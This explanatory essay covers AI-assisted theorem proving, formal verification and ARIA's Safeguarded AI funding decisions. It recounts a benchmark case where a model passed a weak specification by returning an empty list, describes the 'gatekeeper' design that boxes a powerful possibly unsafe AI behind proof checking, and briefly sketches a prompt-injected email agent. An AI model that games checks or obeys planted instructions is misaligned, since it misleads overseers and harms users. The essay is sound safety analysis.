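# Why safety-minded funders back or avoid AI mathematics

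## What is AI mathematics, and what does it have to do with safety?

AI mathematics is the use of AI systems to find, write or check mathematical proofs, together with the data and software those systems need. Since 2024, a British research agency, an American military research agency and the philanthropic arm of a trading firm have begun funding it. Some backers expect it to make software safer, and perhaps AI itself. Others want to produce more mathematics faster. Some people who worry about the risks of AI think safety funders shouldn't support it, because improving AI's reasoning about theorems may improve its reasoning about everything else. Judging these positions requires some knowledge of the tools, especially what a computer-checked proof does and doesn't guarantee.

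### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is software in which a person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language and a small trusted program, called the kernel, checks every step. Much of the work in AI mathematics uses a proof assistant called Lean. Lean's developers say its kernel does nothing but check proofs, and that its logic is simple enough for outsiders to build their own checkers. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, calls for a kernel of a few thousand lines, so that no one has to trust anything else, including the AI. De Moura has an interest in Lean's success, but the argument for a small kernel holds for any proof assistant built this way.

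Proofs in Lean draw on Mathlib, a shared library of checked mathematics that held over 200,000 theorems from 750 contributors in early 2026. A prover, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, is an AI system that produces proofs, usually for a proof assistant to check. General-purpose models can now produce proofs too, and AI systems have settled problems that had been open for decades. A prover can guess freely because the kernel rejects invalid proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

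Most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose, so someone has to translate it before a proof assistant can check it. Autoformalization does this automatically. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) defines it as translating natural-language mathematics into the language of a proof assistant. The kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that a formal statement can compile (Lean accepts it as well formed) without meaning what the original meant, because a textbook sentence takes part of its meaning from conventions that the author set down elsewhere or never wrote down. For instance, some algebra books require a ring to have a multiplicative identity and others don't, so the translator has to know which convention the book uses.

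Formal verification uses the same machinery to prove that a computer program or system meets a precise written requirement, called its specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) describes a specification as the intent behind a program, written in a formal language. It sets out the kinds of input and output the program has and the conditions they must satisfy. A proof covers every input, while ordinary testing tries only some.

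### A sorting routine that passes by returning nothing

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of numbers and a proof that it works. The programmer writes a specification requiring that, for every input list, the output $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is in order, meaning $y_i \le y_j$ whenever $i < j$.

Insertion sort meets this requirement. The routine takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place in a list that is already in order. *Specifications in Practice*, a chapter of a programming course, gives the routine in Lean with a full proof by induction. The empty list is in order. Suppose a new number $x$ is inserted into an ordered list whose first element is $h$. If $x \le h$, then $x$ goes in front, and it is no larger than anything behind it because $h$ was the smallest element. If $x > h$, then $h$ stays in front and $x$ goes somewhere behind it. Everything behind $h$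 is then either $x$ or one of the old elements, and $h$ is no larger than any of those. The list stays in order in both cases, so it is in order after the last insertion. Lean's kernel checks each of these steps, and the conclusion holds for lists of every length.

Here is another program that meets the specification, with its proof, in Lean:

```
def InOrder (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
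  ∀ xs, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs)

def lazySort : List Nat → List Nat :=
  fun _ => []

theorem lazySort_passes : InOrder lazySort :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The opening definition is the specification. The program, `lazySort`, ignores its input and returns the empty list. The theorem at the end states that `lazySort` meets the specification. Its one-line proof is that an empty list contains no two numbers, so none can be out of order. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the theorem is true, but the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. With that condition added, `lazySort` fails on [3, 1, 2]. The added condition wouldn't be enough on its own, since a program that returns its input unchanged would meet it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of numbers.

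A language model has satisfied a flawed specification without doing the task. One task in the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order and set one condition on its contents: a number is in the output if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the output. The writer presumably meant that the output should contain the same numbers as the input, with no repeats. But half of the "if and only if" is trivially true, because any number that occurs once in the output is in the output. The other half only rules out repeats and numbers that aren't in the input. The output can therefore omit any of the input's numbers, and the checker accepted the model's answer, an empty list. A comment in the same file gave [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123] as the correct output for a sample input, so one ordinary test would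 have caught the error.

The team inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. AI systems had translated many of those specifications from one programming language to another, so the rate may not apply to careful engineering. But experts can also miss weak specifications. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes one that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It was for finding the elements that two lists share, but it required only that every element of the result be in both lists, with no repeats, so the empty list satisfies it.

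An automated check found that error. The check takes examples of correct behaviour and tests whether the specification accepts the correct outputs, then changes the outputs to make them wrong and tests whether it rejects them. The "in order" specification would fail the second test because, for the input [3, 1, 2], it accepts [1, 2] as well as the correct output, [1, 2, 3]. Such checks help a good deal, but they start from examples that somebody has approved, and Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is right.

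### The link to safety

Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of the benchmark's co-authors, describes the hope behind this work in *Provably Safe AI*. A person writes a specification, and an AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. A small program called the kernel then checks the proof. The person doesn't have to trust the AI, because even an AI that is careless or trying to insert a flaw must produce a valid proof to pass the check.

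There is some evidence that this works on real software. De Moura's essay describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. Claude also proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under about a gigabyte gives back the original, which no number of tests could establish. But as in the sorting example, the theorem doesn't cover everything the program should do. A "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy it too, if the decompressor also does nothing. Claude's version passed the library's ordinary test suite as well, which helped to cover that gap.

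Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit. That is manageable for a compression library, but much harder when the requirement is that an AI system controlling a power grid should do no harm. Ammann proposes stating such requirements against a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, for example as an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. A proof of that bound applies only to the model, so the kernel can accept it even if the model leaves out something that matters on the real grid. Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is not a mathematical question.

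### Three terms from the funding debate

Capability spillover is progress in general or dangerous AI abilities caused by work done for another purpose. A prover trained to verify code might get better at long chains of reasoning, and therefore also at finding ways to break into that code. *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?*, an early forum post on the worry, expresses hope that machine proving would make AI motivation easier to understand but cannot bound what superhuman mathematical reasoning might be able to solve.

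Differential progress means advancing protective technology faster than the dangerous technology it guards against. A funder who reasons this way can accept work that also advances the dangerous technology, as long as it advances the protective technology more.

Counterfactual impact is the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. A million-pound grant for a tool that a company would have released the same year has very little counterfactual impact, however good the tool is. ARIA's definition of a programme requires it to aim at something unlikely to happen without the agency's intervention.

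### Who pays

The state agency ARIA is backing its *Safeguarded AI* programme with £59 million. The programme's stated goal is to let fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, so that people can safely use AI where correctness is essential. Ammann writes that the original 2024 plan aimed to reduce the risks from advanced AI. The May 2026 version puts more weight on making society resilient.

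The AI for Math Fund is a philanthropic fund whose stated purpose is to advance the pace and impact of mathematical discovery. Renaissance Philanthropy, a US nonprofit, runs it, and the trading firm XTX Markets is its founding donor. The fund looks for projects that are less likely to happen in the ordinary course of things, which is effectively a counterfactual test. Renaissance Philanthropy (2025) put the fund's total at $31.5 million and invited applications until March 30, 2026. The dateline on that announcement is evidently a year too early.

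DARPA, the research agency of the US military, runs a programme called Exponentiating Mathematics (*expMath*). It aims to speed up pure mathematics radically by developing an AI "co-author" that can propose and prove useful abstractions. When a prospective applicant asked about uses in software, engineering or business, DARPA (2025) replied that the programme focuses on pure mathematics. DARPA's call for proposals includes safer AI algorithms in a list of hard problems, alongside climate models and quantum computing, but one entry in such a list is weak evidence that safety is an aim of the programme.

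Other funders are foundations and funds that make grants to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. They have no particular attachment to mathematics, so they weigh a grant for a prover against every other way of lowering the risk.

From here on, a safety-motivated funder means one whose stated aim includes reducing the risks of advanced AI. Of these four kinds of funder, only ARIA and the AI-risk grantmakers qualify. The term describes motive rather than effect, so DARPA's money could still make software safer and ARIA's could still speed up AI.

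### What the money buys

A grant for "AI and mathematics" can pay for quite different things, and the case for or against it depends a lot on which.

A funder can pay for stronger provers, meaning AI systems that find more proofs or harder ones. DARPA's co-author is one example. Spillover is the most direct worry with this kind of work, since the product is a more capable AI system. It is also the work that AI companies are most likely to do first. ARIA had set aside £18 million for fine-tuning machine-learning models, but moved the money elsewhere when commercial AI advanced faster than the agency had expected.

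A grant for AI mathematics can pay for training data, such as collections of theorems, proofs and problems. The AI for Math Fund lists larger, better and more varied datasets among its goals. Once a dataset is public, any developer can train on it, whatever the donor intended.

Funding for AI mathematics can pay for proof-checking software and libraries. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* describes funding split evenly between Mathlib and the nonprofit that develops Lean. Most of ARIA's tooling work is also of this kind, including software that helps people write and audit specifications, the step left to people in the sorting example.

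A funder can also pay for applications to real systems. ARIA is currently focusing on cybersecurity. In 2026 it called for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them. Funders of this work can inspect a specific piece of software and a specific theorem about it.

These categories overlap, especially the middle two. Renaissance Philanthropy describes better proof systems and a bigger Mathlib as sources of datasets for future AI tools. De Moura says one advantage of Lean-style proof assistants is that they give an AI feedback after every step, showing what remains to be proved. This feedback is useful for improving provers as well as for checking their work. Tools for judging specifications can also help improve provers. Lahiri describes a system called Auto-Verus that used such measures to select good machine-written specifications and proofs,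 trained on them, and reached 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o working without examples.

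## Why did ARIA fund machine-made proofs, and why did it want part of the work kept secure?

ARIA's case for machine-made proofs started from a distrust of testing. David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme as its director, made the case in its 2024 thesis. Before releasing a model, developers mostly test it in two ways. They run evaluations, in which they give the model a finite set of questions, sample its answers and estimate how often it does something unsafe. They also red-team it by asking skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Either method can find problems, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist, since users will try prompts that no tester thought of and build the model into larger programs that no tester saw.

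Dalrymple wanted a statement about every situation the system might plausibly meet. Write $\mathcal{I}$ for the set of those situations and $C$ for one of them. The developer may deploy the system only if

$$\text{for every } C \in \mathcal{I}: \quad \Pr(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p,$$

where $p$ is a level of risk that people have agreed to accept. The set is infinite, so testing can't establish this, but a proof can, as in the sorting example.

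Very little research was going into guarantees of this kind. Dalrymple thought this was because most people considered them either impossible or too slow and limited to compete with using frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) directly. Proving even simple properties of software has taken a lot of highly specialised labour. Dalrymple bet that AI could supply that labour, which is why a programme about AI risk needed provers. Because a simple program checks the proofs, even an AI too opaque to trust can do useful safety work.

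### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple calls the whole arrangement a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools and checking software that stands between a powerful AI system and the place where people want to use it.

Experts first write a formal model of the surroundings, or world model, with help from AI assistants that read scientific papers and data and propose additions. People review every addition, much as programmers review changes to shared code. An earlier version of the thesis limits these assistants to roughly human-level ability, presumably because a much cleverer system could make mistakes that its reviewers would miss.

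Next comes the specification of acceptable outcomes. Dalrymple wanted the people affected to take part in setting it, and gave this example of what the result might look like:

$$\Pr_{\omega}\big(\exists v:\ \text{Harmed}(v) \text{ if the AI acts, and not } \text{Harmed}(v) \text{ if it does nothing}\big) < 10^{-4}$$

Here $\omega$ stands for everything the world model leaves uncertain, and $v$ for a person. The formula requires a chance of less than one in 10,000 that someone comes to harm who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. "Harmed" must be defined within the world model, so the model has to come first.

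A much more powerful AI then proposes a controller, the program that will run the power station or the warehouse, along with a proof certificate. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes a certificate as an easy-to-check argument that the controller combined with the world model satisfies the specification. The AI that writes it may be far beyond human ability and unsafe to use directly. In ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, this system sits in a secure "box" and may release only solutions with their certificates. ARIA also wanted the certificate to show that the solution was unique, presumably so that the AI couldn't hide anything in its choice among several valid answers.

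Finally, the certificate goes through a proof checker. If it fails, the software reports an error or a counterexample and the AI tries again. If it passes, people can deploy the controller, and monitoring software then checks for signs that the real environment no longer behaves like the model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines this family of approaches as combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. The definition doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether anyone understands its inner workings. The paper's 17 authors included Yoshua Bengio, who became the ARIA programme's scientific director, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

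### A small electricity grid

*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives "always maintain Y minutes of backup power" as an example of a rule that grid experts could turn into mathematics. In one fictional case, a town has wind turbines, a battery and a backup generator. Its engineers want a neural network to decide every six minutes how hard to run the generator, and their rule is to keep half an hour of backup power at all times.

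Let $b_t$ be the energy in the battery in megawatt-hours, $g_t$ the generator's output in megawatts, and $n_t$ the town's demand minus whatever the wind supplies. Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so, ignoring losses and the case of a full battery, the world model is

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.1\,(g_t - n_t), \qquad 0 \le n_t \le 10.$$

The inequality is an assumption that the town never needs more than 10 megawatts beyond what the wind provides. Half an hour at 10 megawatts is 5 megawatt-hours, so the specification is $b_t \ge 5$ at every step, for every possible sequence of demands.

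The proof is by induction. Suppose the battery starts with at least 5 megawatt-hours and still has at least 5 at step $t$. In the worst case demand is 10, which leaves $b_t + 0.1(g_t - 10)$ in the battery. That is at least 5 exactly when

$$g_t \ge 60 - 10\,b_t.$$

With 5 megawatt-hours in the battery, the generator has to supply at least 10 megawatts. With 5.5 it has to supply at least 5, and from 6 upwards it can be off. To cover infinitely many futures, a proof only has to show that the network's output never falls below this minimum when the battery holds between 5 and 6 megawatt-hours, whatever the other inputs are. If the network ever outputs 6 megawatts at a battery level of 5.2, where the minimum is 8, no valid proof exists. Engineers can add that case to the training data and retrain the network.

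The first step is autoformalization, which here means translating the engineers' English rule into formal mathematics. The rule was ambiguous, because "half an hour of backup" could mean half an hour at peak demand or at average demand. The translation above used peak demand. Using average demand would have given a smaller reserve and an equally valid proof. For a national grid, somebody has to translate many rules like this, along with the physical facts about the equipment, which are spread over spreadsheets, technical drawings and research papers. Dalrymple wanted AI to draft those translations and experts to check them.

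The prover is needed for the induction. In the town, a person can see that 5 megawatt-hours is the right boundary to use in the proof and work out what the network must do near it. A real grid has thousands of interacting parts, and its controller may be a very large network, so finding the right boundary and proving that the network keeps the system within it is a job for a machine. Dalrymple lists several known forms of argument that a prover could use. One of them, the barrier certificate, extends the town's proof to more complicated systems. It describes a boundary around the safe states and shows that the system never crosses it.

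The specification does not cover cost, so a controller that runs the generator at full power all day would satisfy it. ARIA therefore also wanted formal measures of how well a controller does its job, and planned to compare the new controllers with existing ones on performance as well as safety.

Dalrymple's article suggests what better control might be worth. Britain's grid operator spends over £3 billion a year balancing supply and demand, and it keeps fossil-fuel plants ready even when renewable power is plentiful because operators can't tell exactly how close they are to a blackout. One of ARIA's grants went to an Oxford project on coordinating small devices on the grid. Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* page explains that AI methods for this exist, but grid operators won't adopt them without safety guarantees. This gives companies a commercial reason to want the guarantees.

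### Three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas and aimed each at a particular kind of sceptic.

Technical Area 1, "Scaffolding", was for people who think nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. It would produce the languages for writing world models and specifications, the proof checker, and an interface that experts in power grids or epidemics could use without being mathematicians. It later included social scientists, who would work out how groups should decide which risks are acceptable.

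Technical Area 2, "Machine Learning", was a response to the view that training an AI to satisfy such a specification could never be economically competitive. Its task was to build the AI parts of the gatekeeper and demonstrate, at least in simulation, a controller with proven safety bounds that outperformed controllers without them.

Technical Area 3, "Applications", was for people who expect the economy to keep using ordinary AI whatever the alternatives. Teams would apply the tools in energy, telecommunications, clinical trials or similar fields, and at least one team would finish with a product that an organisation used.

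The emphasis on economic value is also about safety. The thesis contains a small game-theoretic model in which two powers each choose between ordinary AI and AI restricted to systems with guarantees. Dalrymple describes the common view as being that the restricted route would take 30 years of research and yield 3% of the profit of unrestricted AI during that time. With those figures, neither side wants to cooperate. If a successful programme convinced people that the figures were more like 13 years and 6%, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

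Dalrymple's most hopeful case assumes that the restricted route takes 10 years and yields 16.9% of unrestricted profit in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5.33% a year, the first decade accounts for about 40.5% of all future value and later years for 59.5%. The restricted route therefore keeps about two thirds of the total value ($0.169 \times 0.405 + 0.595 \approx 0.66$), because most of it comes after the first decade.

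The model's result depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is with ordinary AI. In Dalrymple's own sensitivity check, the game is a stag hunt only at middling probabilities. When the probability is low, it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking the agreement. So the argument should mainly persuade people who already think the danger is substantial.

### What the machine-learning team was supposed to build

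The first version of the thesis gave Technical Area 2 a strand called "Proof-search ML". ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) replaced the strands with four objectives for a single team.

The first objective was world-modelling. The team would adapt existing frontier models to translate human knowledge into formal models, and those models back into ordinary language. This extends autoformalization beyond mathematics, because the source could be a spreadsheet or a time series as well as a textbook.

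The coherent reasoning objective was to draw correct conclusions from a world model fast enough to be useful. Exact calculation is often infeasible for a large model, but neural networks can approximate the answer or guide a slower exact method towards promising cases.

For safety verification, the team would build AI that checks whether a particular action or plan meets the specification. The strongest result it might deliver was a proof certificate, found by proof search, but ARIA also allowed methods that estimate the probability of harm and are certain to reach the right answer only if they run forever. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, but ARIA accepted level 7 for its verification objective.

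Guaranteed policy training would produce the controllers. Each would perform well in normal conditions and carry a guarantee for a limited period, such as the next hour. A backup controller with stronger guarantees but worse performance would take over whenever verification of the main one failed. In one design, the system checks before every action that the backup could still recover afterwards.

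*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes how to train the provers that such a team would need. One model translates statements from the mathematical and computer-science literature into formal language, and another tries to prove them. If a proof succeeds and the formal statement is useful in the same places as the informal one, the translation is probably right. Both models then train on the result, so they improve together with little need for human examples.

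The paper also argues that this kind of AI would be fairly safe to train. It would interact only with a proof checker and know little outside mathematics and computer science, so it would have few opportunities to seek power. That argument may hold for a system trained from scratch in this way, but it doesn't apply to ARIA's plan to start from mainstream frontier models, which had already learned from a large part of the internet.

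### What if the world model is wrong?

Andrew Dickson made the main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, it would be very hard to get data accurate enough for strong guarantees. Suppose a cold snap pushes the fictional town's net demand to 14 megawatts. If the battery holds 5 megawatt-hours and the generator can supply at most 12 megawatts, the battery falls to 4.8 megawatt-hours within six minutes. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that net demand never exceeds 10 megawatts.

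Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a controller proved safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality over those steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Martinez Suñe, answering Dickson, likewise points out that the approach offers a quantified risk, not a failure rate of zero.

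This is a good reply to the charge of overconfidence, but the guarantee weakens with each action the controller takes. The town's controller acts 240 times a day, so if $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 98% for one day and 49% for thirty. Estimating $\varepsilon$ also takes data and judgement about the real world, as testing did. Monitoring helps because software in the town could detect demand passing 10 megawatts and switch to a backup plan, such as cutting power to non-essential users.

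Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI able to cause a complicated catastrophe would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong.

Specifications are difficult too, because "harm" is vague and measurable stand-ins for it tend to fail once a powerful system optimises for them. The paper responds that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that AI can help by criticising draft specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. It also suggests starting with things that are easy to specify, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials. This answer seems adequate for such narrow uses, but the paper concedes that the problem is hard for a general-purpose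 assistant that should never give harmful advice.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names Dickson's essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive criticisms. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, and thinks offering it in place of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA had set out to disprove that last point by experiment.

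### The terms of the £18 million grant

ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning work with a single grant to one organisation, worth almost a third of the programme's budget. It first offered up to five teams about £1 million to share while they spent three and a half months preparing full proposals. In June 2025, it opened the main competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October. The winner would work from early 2026 to the end of 2027.

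The host had to be a UK-based non-profit, and universities couldn't run the work directly. ARIA explained in a footnote that it didn't expect for-profit companies or universities to meet its standards of governance and security. Both could still take part by setting up an affiliated non-profit. A leading AI company, for example, could provide its brand, money and licensed technology, but the new body needed a separate board and legal structure.

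That board's sole mission would be to make sure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity and society at large. The rule covered algorithms, models, code, products and access over the internet. Applicants had to explain how they would stop future profits from compromising the mission, and how they would keep the organisation's inventions from passing to a successor company.

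Applicants also had to show evidence of funding commitments from other sources worth at least 20% of the grant, or £3.6 million, though these could be conditional on winning. The money would pay for non-research running costs and add to the research budget. ARIA wanted the organisation to become independent of it eventually.

The technical work had to be done in a secure environment, with serious measures against leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and concrete algorithmic ideas. Protecting weights mostly takes computer security, but ideas are harder to protect because researchers remember them. The thesis mentions strict non-disclosure agreements and rules about devices.

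ARIA relaxed its position on inventions a little over time. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, like the thesis, allowed the host to file patents but stated that most patentable inventions "should more likely be protected as trade secrets". A patent makes an invention public in return for a temporary monopoly, so patenting would have disclosed work that ARIA wanted kept secure. By June 2025 ARIA had dropped any fixed requirement and asked applicants to propose their own rules.

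The application's page limits show how much the organisational questions mattered to ARIA. Applicants had up to 40 pages to answer them and up to 10 for the technical questions. ARIA also reserved the right not to fund any applicant.

### Funding the work and containing it

ARIA said it set these conditions because of the "potential externalities" of poor security or risk management, meaning harm to people outside the project. In the thesis, Dalrymple wrote more bluntly that success in the machine-learning work "would substantially facilitate AI misuse" as well as reducing the risk of accidents.

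ARIA wanted part of the work kept secure because the gatekeeper method, which helps prevent AI accidents, also makes AI more useful to anyone with bad intentions. The method is meant to make AI reliably meet a specification, but the checker can't distinguish a good specification from a bad one. With a different specification and a good enough model, the same tools that produce a controller guaranteed to keep a grid running could produce a plan guaranteed to bring it down.

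A funder who believes this could refuse to pay for the work, but ARIA chose to fund it and contain the results. It wanted secrecy only for the AI that produced the models, proofs and controllers. The languages, proof checker and interfaces of Technical Area 1 were to be open source by default, because Dalrymple hoped that rival countries or companies would one day check each other's certificates, and nobody would rely on a checker that a rival kept secret. Teams in Technical Area 3 could treat their products as ordinary commercial property.

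This approach lets a cautious funder support proof checkers without also publishing better provers, which is more precise than accepting or rejecting "AI mathematics" as a whole. But outside researchers can't build on secret work or find its mistakes. The host would also have had to set up an unusually secure institution and carry out an ambitious research plan in about two years.

Containment also covers only leaks from the funded organisation. ARIA hoped to convince the world that AI with guarantees was practical, and every other laboratory would learn from a convincing demonstration that the problem is worth attacking. ARIA did not intend containment to slow the research. In one of its technical questions, it asked how applicants would use automated AI research to make progress "even faster".

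Another question asked applicants to predict their results over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. If companies were going to reach the same abilities anyway, securing one team's weights would protect very little. ARIA cancelled the competition close to the application deadline, before choosing a host, so nobody found out whether an organisation could meet these terms. Dalrymple explains the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

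## Why did ARIA cancel its machine-learning grant and open its tools to AI companies?

ARIA stopped the £18 million competition because Dalrymple had come to believe AI companies would soon build much of what the winner was meant to build. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that the agency would more likely than not choose nobody. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than it had at the start, because many of the abilities the programme needed now looked likely to arrive soon "by default". One of the colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was an option so close to the application deadline, but quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

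Dalrymple based the decision on the trend across four or five models, not on any one of them. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. METR rates a model by how long the software tasks it can complete would take a skilled person.

The trend is strong evidence about programming and weaker evidence about the grant's other aims. A model that can finish long programming tasks can probably learn to write proofs about programs. The rewriting of zlib in Lean supports this. The AI involved had no special training in theorem proving, as Nora Ammann notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter to potential applicants for ARIA money. But the winner of the grant would also have trained controllers for things like power grids and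 proved limits on the harm those controllers could do. METR's software tasks don't measure that, and AI companies probably have less commercial reason to work on it than on code. Dalrymple expected many, but not all, of the abilities to arrive by default.

The grant would also have paid for an institution with an independent board and strict security. If AI companies develop the same abilities without the grant, they will do so without having agreed to those terms. In the interview, Dalrymple discusses what the grant would have added to research but not what it would have added to governance.

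ARIA moved the £18 million to tooling, the part of the programme that produces languages, proof-checking software and interfaces. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of grants for physical systems such as energy networks, according to Ammann's programme page. Teams from the first round could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. One of these teams, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director.

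### From gatekeepers to resilience

The May 2026 thesis gives a political reason for the change as well as a technical one. The 2024 plan was to show that AI with guarantees could be useful, and thereby build international agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now thinks such an agreement is less likely to come in time.

A gatekeeper also protects people only if nobody can get the same powerful AI without going through it. The 2024 plan assumed that developers might keep high-risk "dual-use" systems, which can be used for harm as well as good, off the open market. According to Ammann's programme page, the pace of AI progress has falsified that hypothesis. If attackers can use a capable model directly, a proof about a power station's controller doesn't stop them from attacking the station's computers. ARIA therefore now aims for what it calls societal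 resilience, which means making the software that society depends on hard to break into, whoever has the AI.

The change weakens the original case for the programme in one respect. Dalrymple had hoped that a profitable controller with proven safety bounds would help persuade rival powers to restrict themselves to AI of that kind. Secure network software may be very useful, but it won't show whether AI with guarantees can run a grid as well as AI without them. Ammann still wants to move on to physical systems later and hopes that working examples will change what people believe is achievable. But the programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for a demonstration on a physical system.

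### A toolkit for fleets of AI agents

Today's proof assistants are designed for people, who read and edit text files. Ammann wants software that many AI agents can use at once, on models and proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any so far. Its core would be a kind of database for formal mathematics that stores models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text. Each agent would work on its own copy, and the copies would merge later. The database could reject new entries that lack a valid proof.

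In the fictional town from the previous section, the safety proof assumes that net demand never exceeds 10 megawatts. Suppose one agent raises that limit to 12 after reading new data, while another makes a small improvement to the controller. Ordinary version-control software would combine the two edits because they are in different files. But with 5 megawatt-hours in the battery and the generator running at the old minimum of 10 megawatts, the battery could fall to 4.8 megawatt-hours in six minutes, and the safety proof would no longer hold. The new database should detect this when the copies merge and identify the broken requirement without rechecking everything else.

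Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, which gave databases a common mathematical foundation and led to the query language SQL. People would spend their time on specifications and assumptions, using tools that look for edge cases a reviewer might miss. If this works, a small team could direct and audit a much larger number of agents. ARIA had committed all its tooling money by May 2026.

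### Eight projects in cybersecurity

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Many of the connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control have moved from dedicated wires to the internet, where attackers can reach them. Dalrymple had come to expect AI to change society sooner, which made it important to get results quickly, and feedback comes much faster in software than in physical systems. DARPA's HACMS programme had also already produced verified flight software that expert attackers couldn't break.

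In May 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Ammann's call for proposals starts from AI's growing skill at finding security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Fixing flaws one at a time favours attackers, who need only one route that the defenders missed. Ammann argues that this advantage comes from the way people now build software. If a specification covers everything a program may do, and a proof shows that the program does nothing else, attackers have no flaw to find. The obstacle has been the labour required. Verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

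This argument applies only to attacks on the code itself, not to phishing, badly configured systems or tampering through suppliers. By the call's estimates, attacks on code account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even for those attacks, the specification may be incomplete, or the builders may have missed a real line of attack.

ARIA therefore planned to pay an independent "red team" to attack everything the "blue teams" build. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component while the red team follows its work and prepares. The red team then has a week to break the component, and in the last week the blue team studies the results and chooses its next target. ARIA expected blue teams to budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, and warned that proposals without a central role for AI were unlikely to win.

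ARIA originally planned to spend £20 million on three to six blue teams and one red team. It has since announced eight research projects worth £22 million. Their subjects include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices, according to Ammann's programme page.

Ammann's call gives an example target for how an agent could be contained, though the funded project may use a different design. Each agent would run in its own compartment and hold unforgeable permission tokens for particular files, tools and network addresses. If $P(A)$ is the set of agent $A$'s permissions, the theorem would be that $A$ can never act outside $P(A)$, and that a helper agent $B$ gets only the permissions that $A$ passes on to it, so $P(B) \subseteq P(A)$.

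Suppose an agent that summarises email opens a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's private correspondence to a stranger. If the agent has permission to read the mailbox but not to send anything, it can't forward the correspondence even if the message fools it. If it also has permission to send email to anyone, it can forward everything without breaking a rule. The theorem limits the damage a compromised agent can do, but it doesn't ensure that the agent behaves well.

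The Android project concerns software that a very large number of people already use. Ammann illustrates a typical requirement for such code with a different example, a server for remote logins. The server must either handle the bytes it receives from the network as the standard prescribes or reject them, and malformed input must never make it misuse memory. A proof that a component of a phone's operating system meets a similar requirement would rule out a class of attacks on that component for everyone who installs the verified version.

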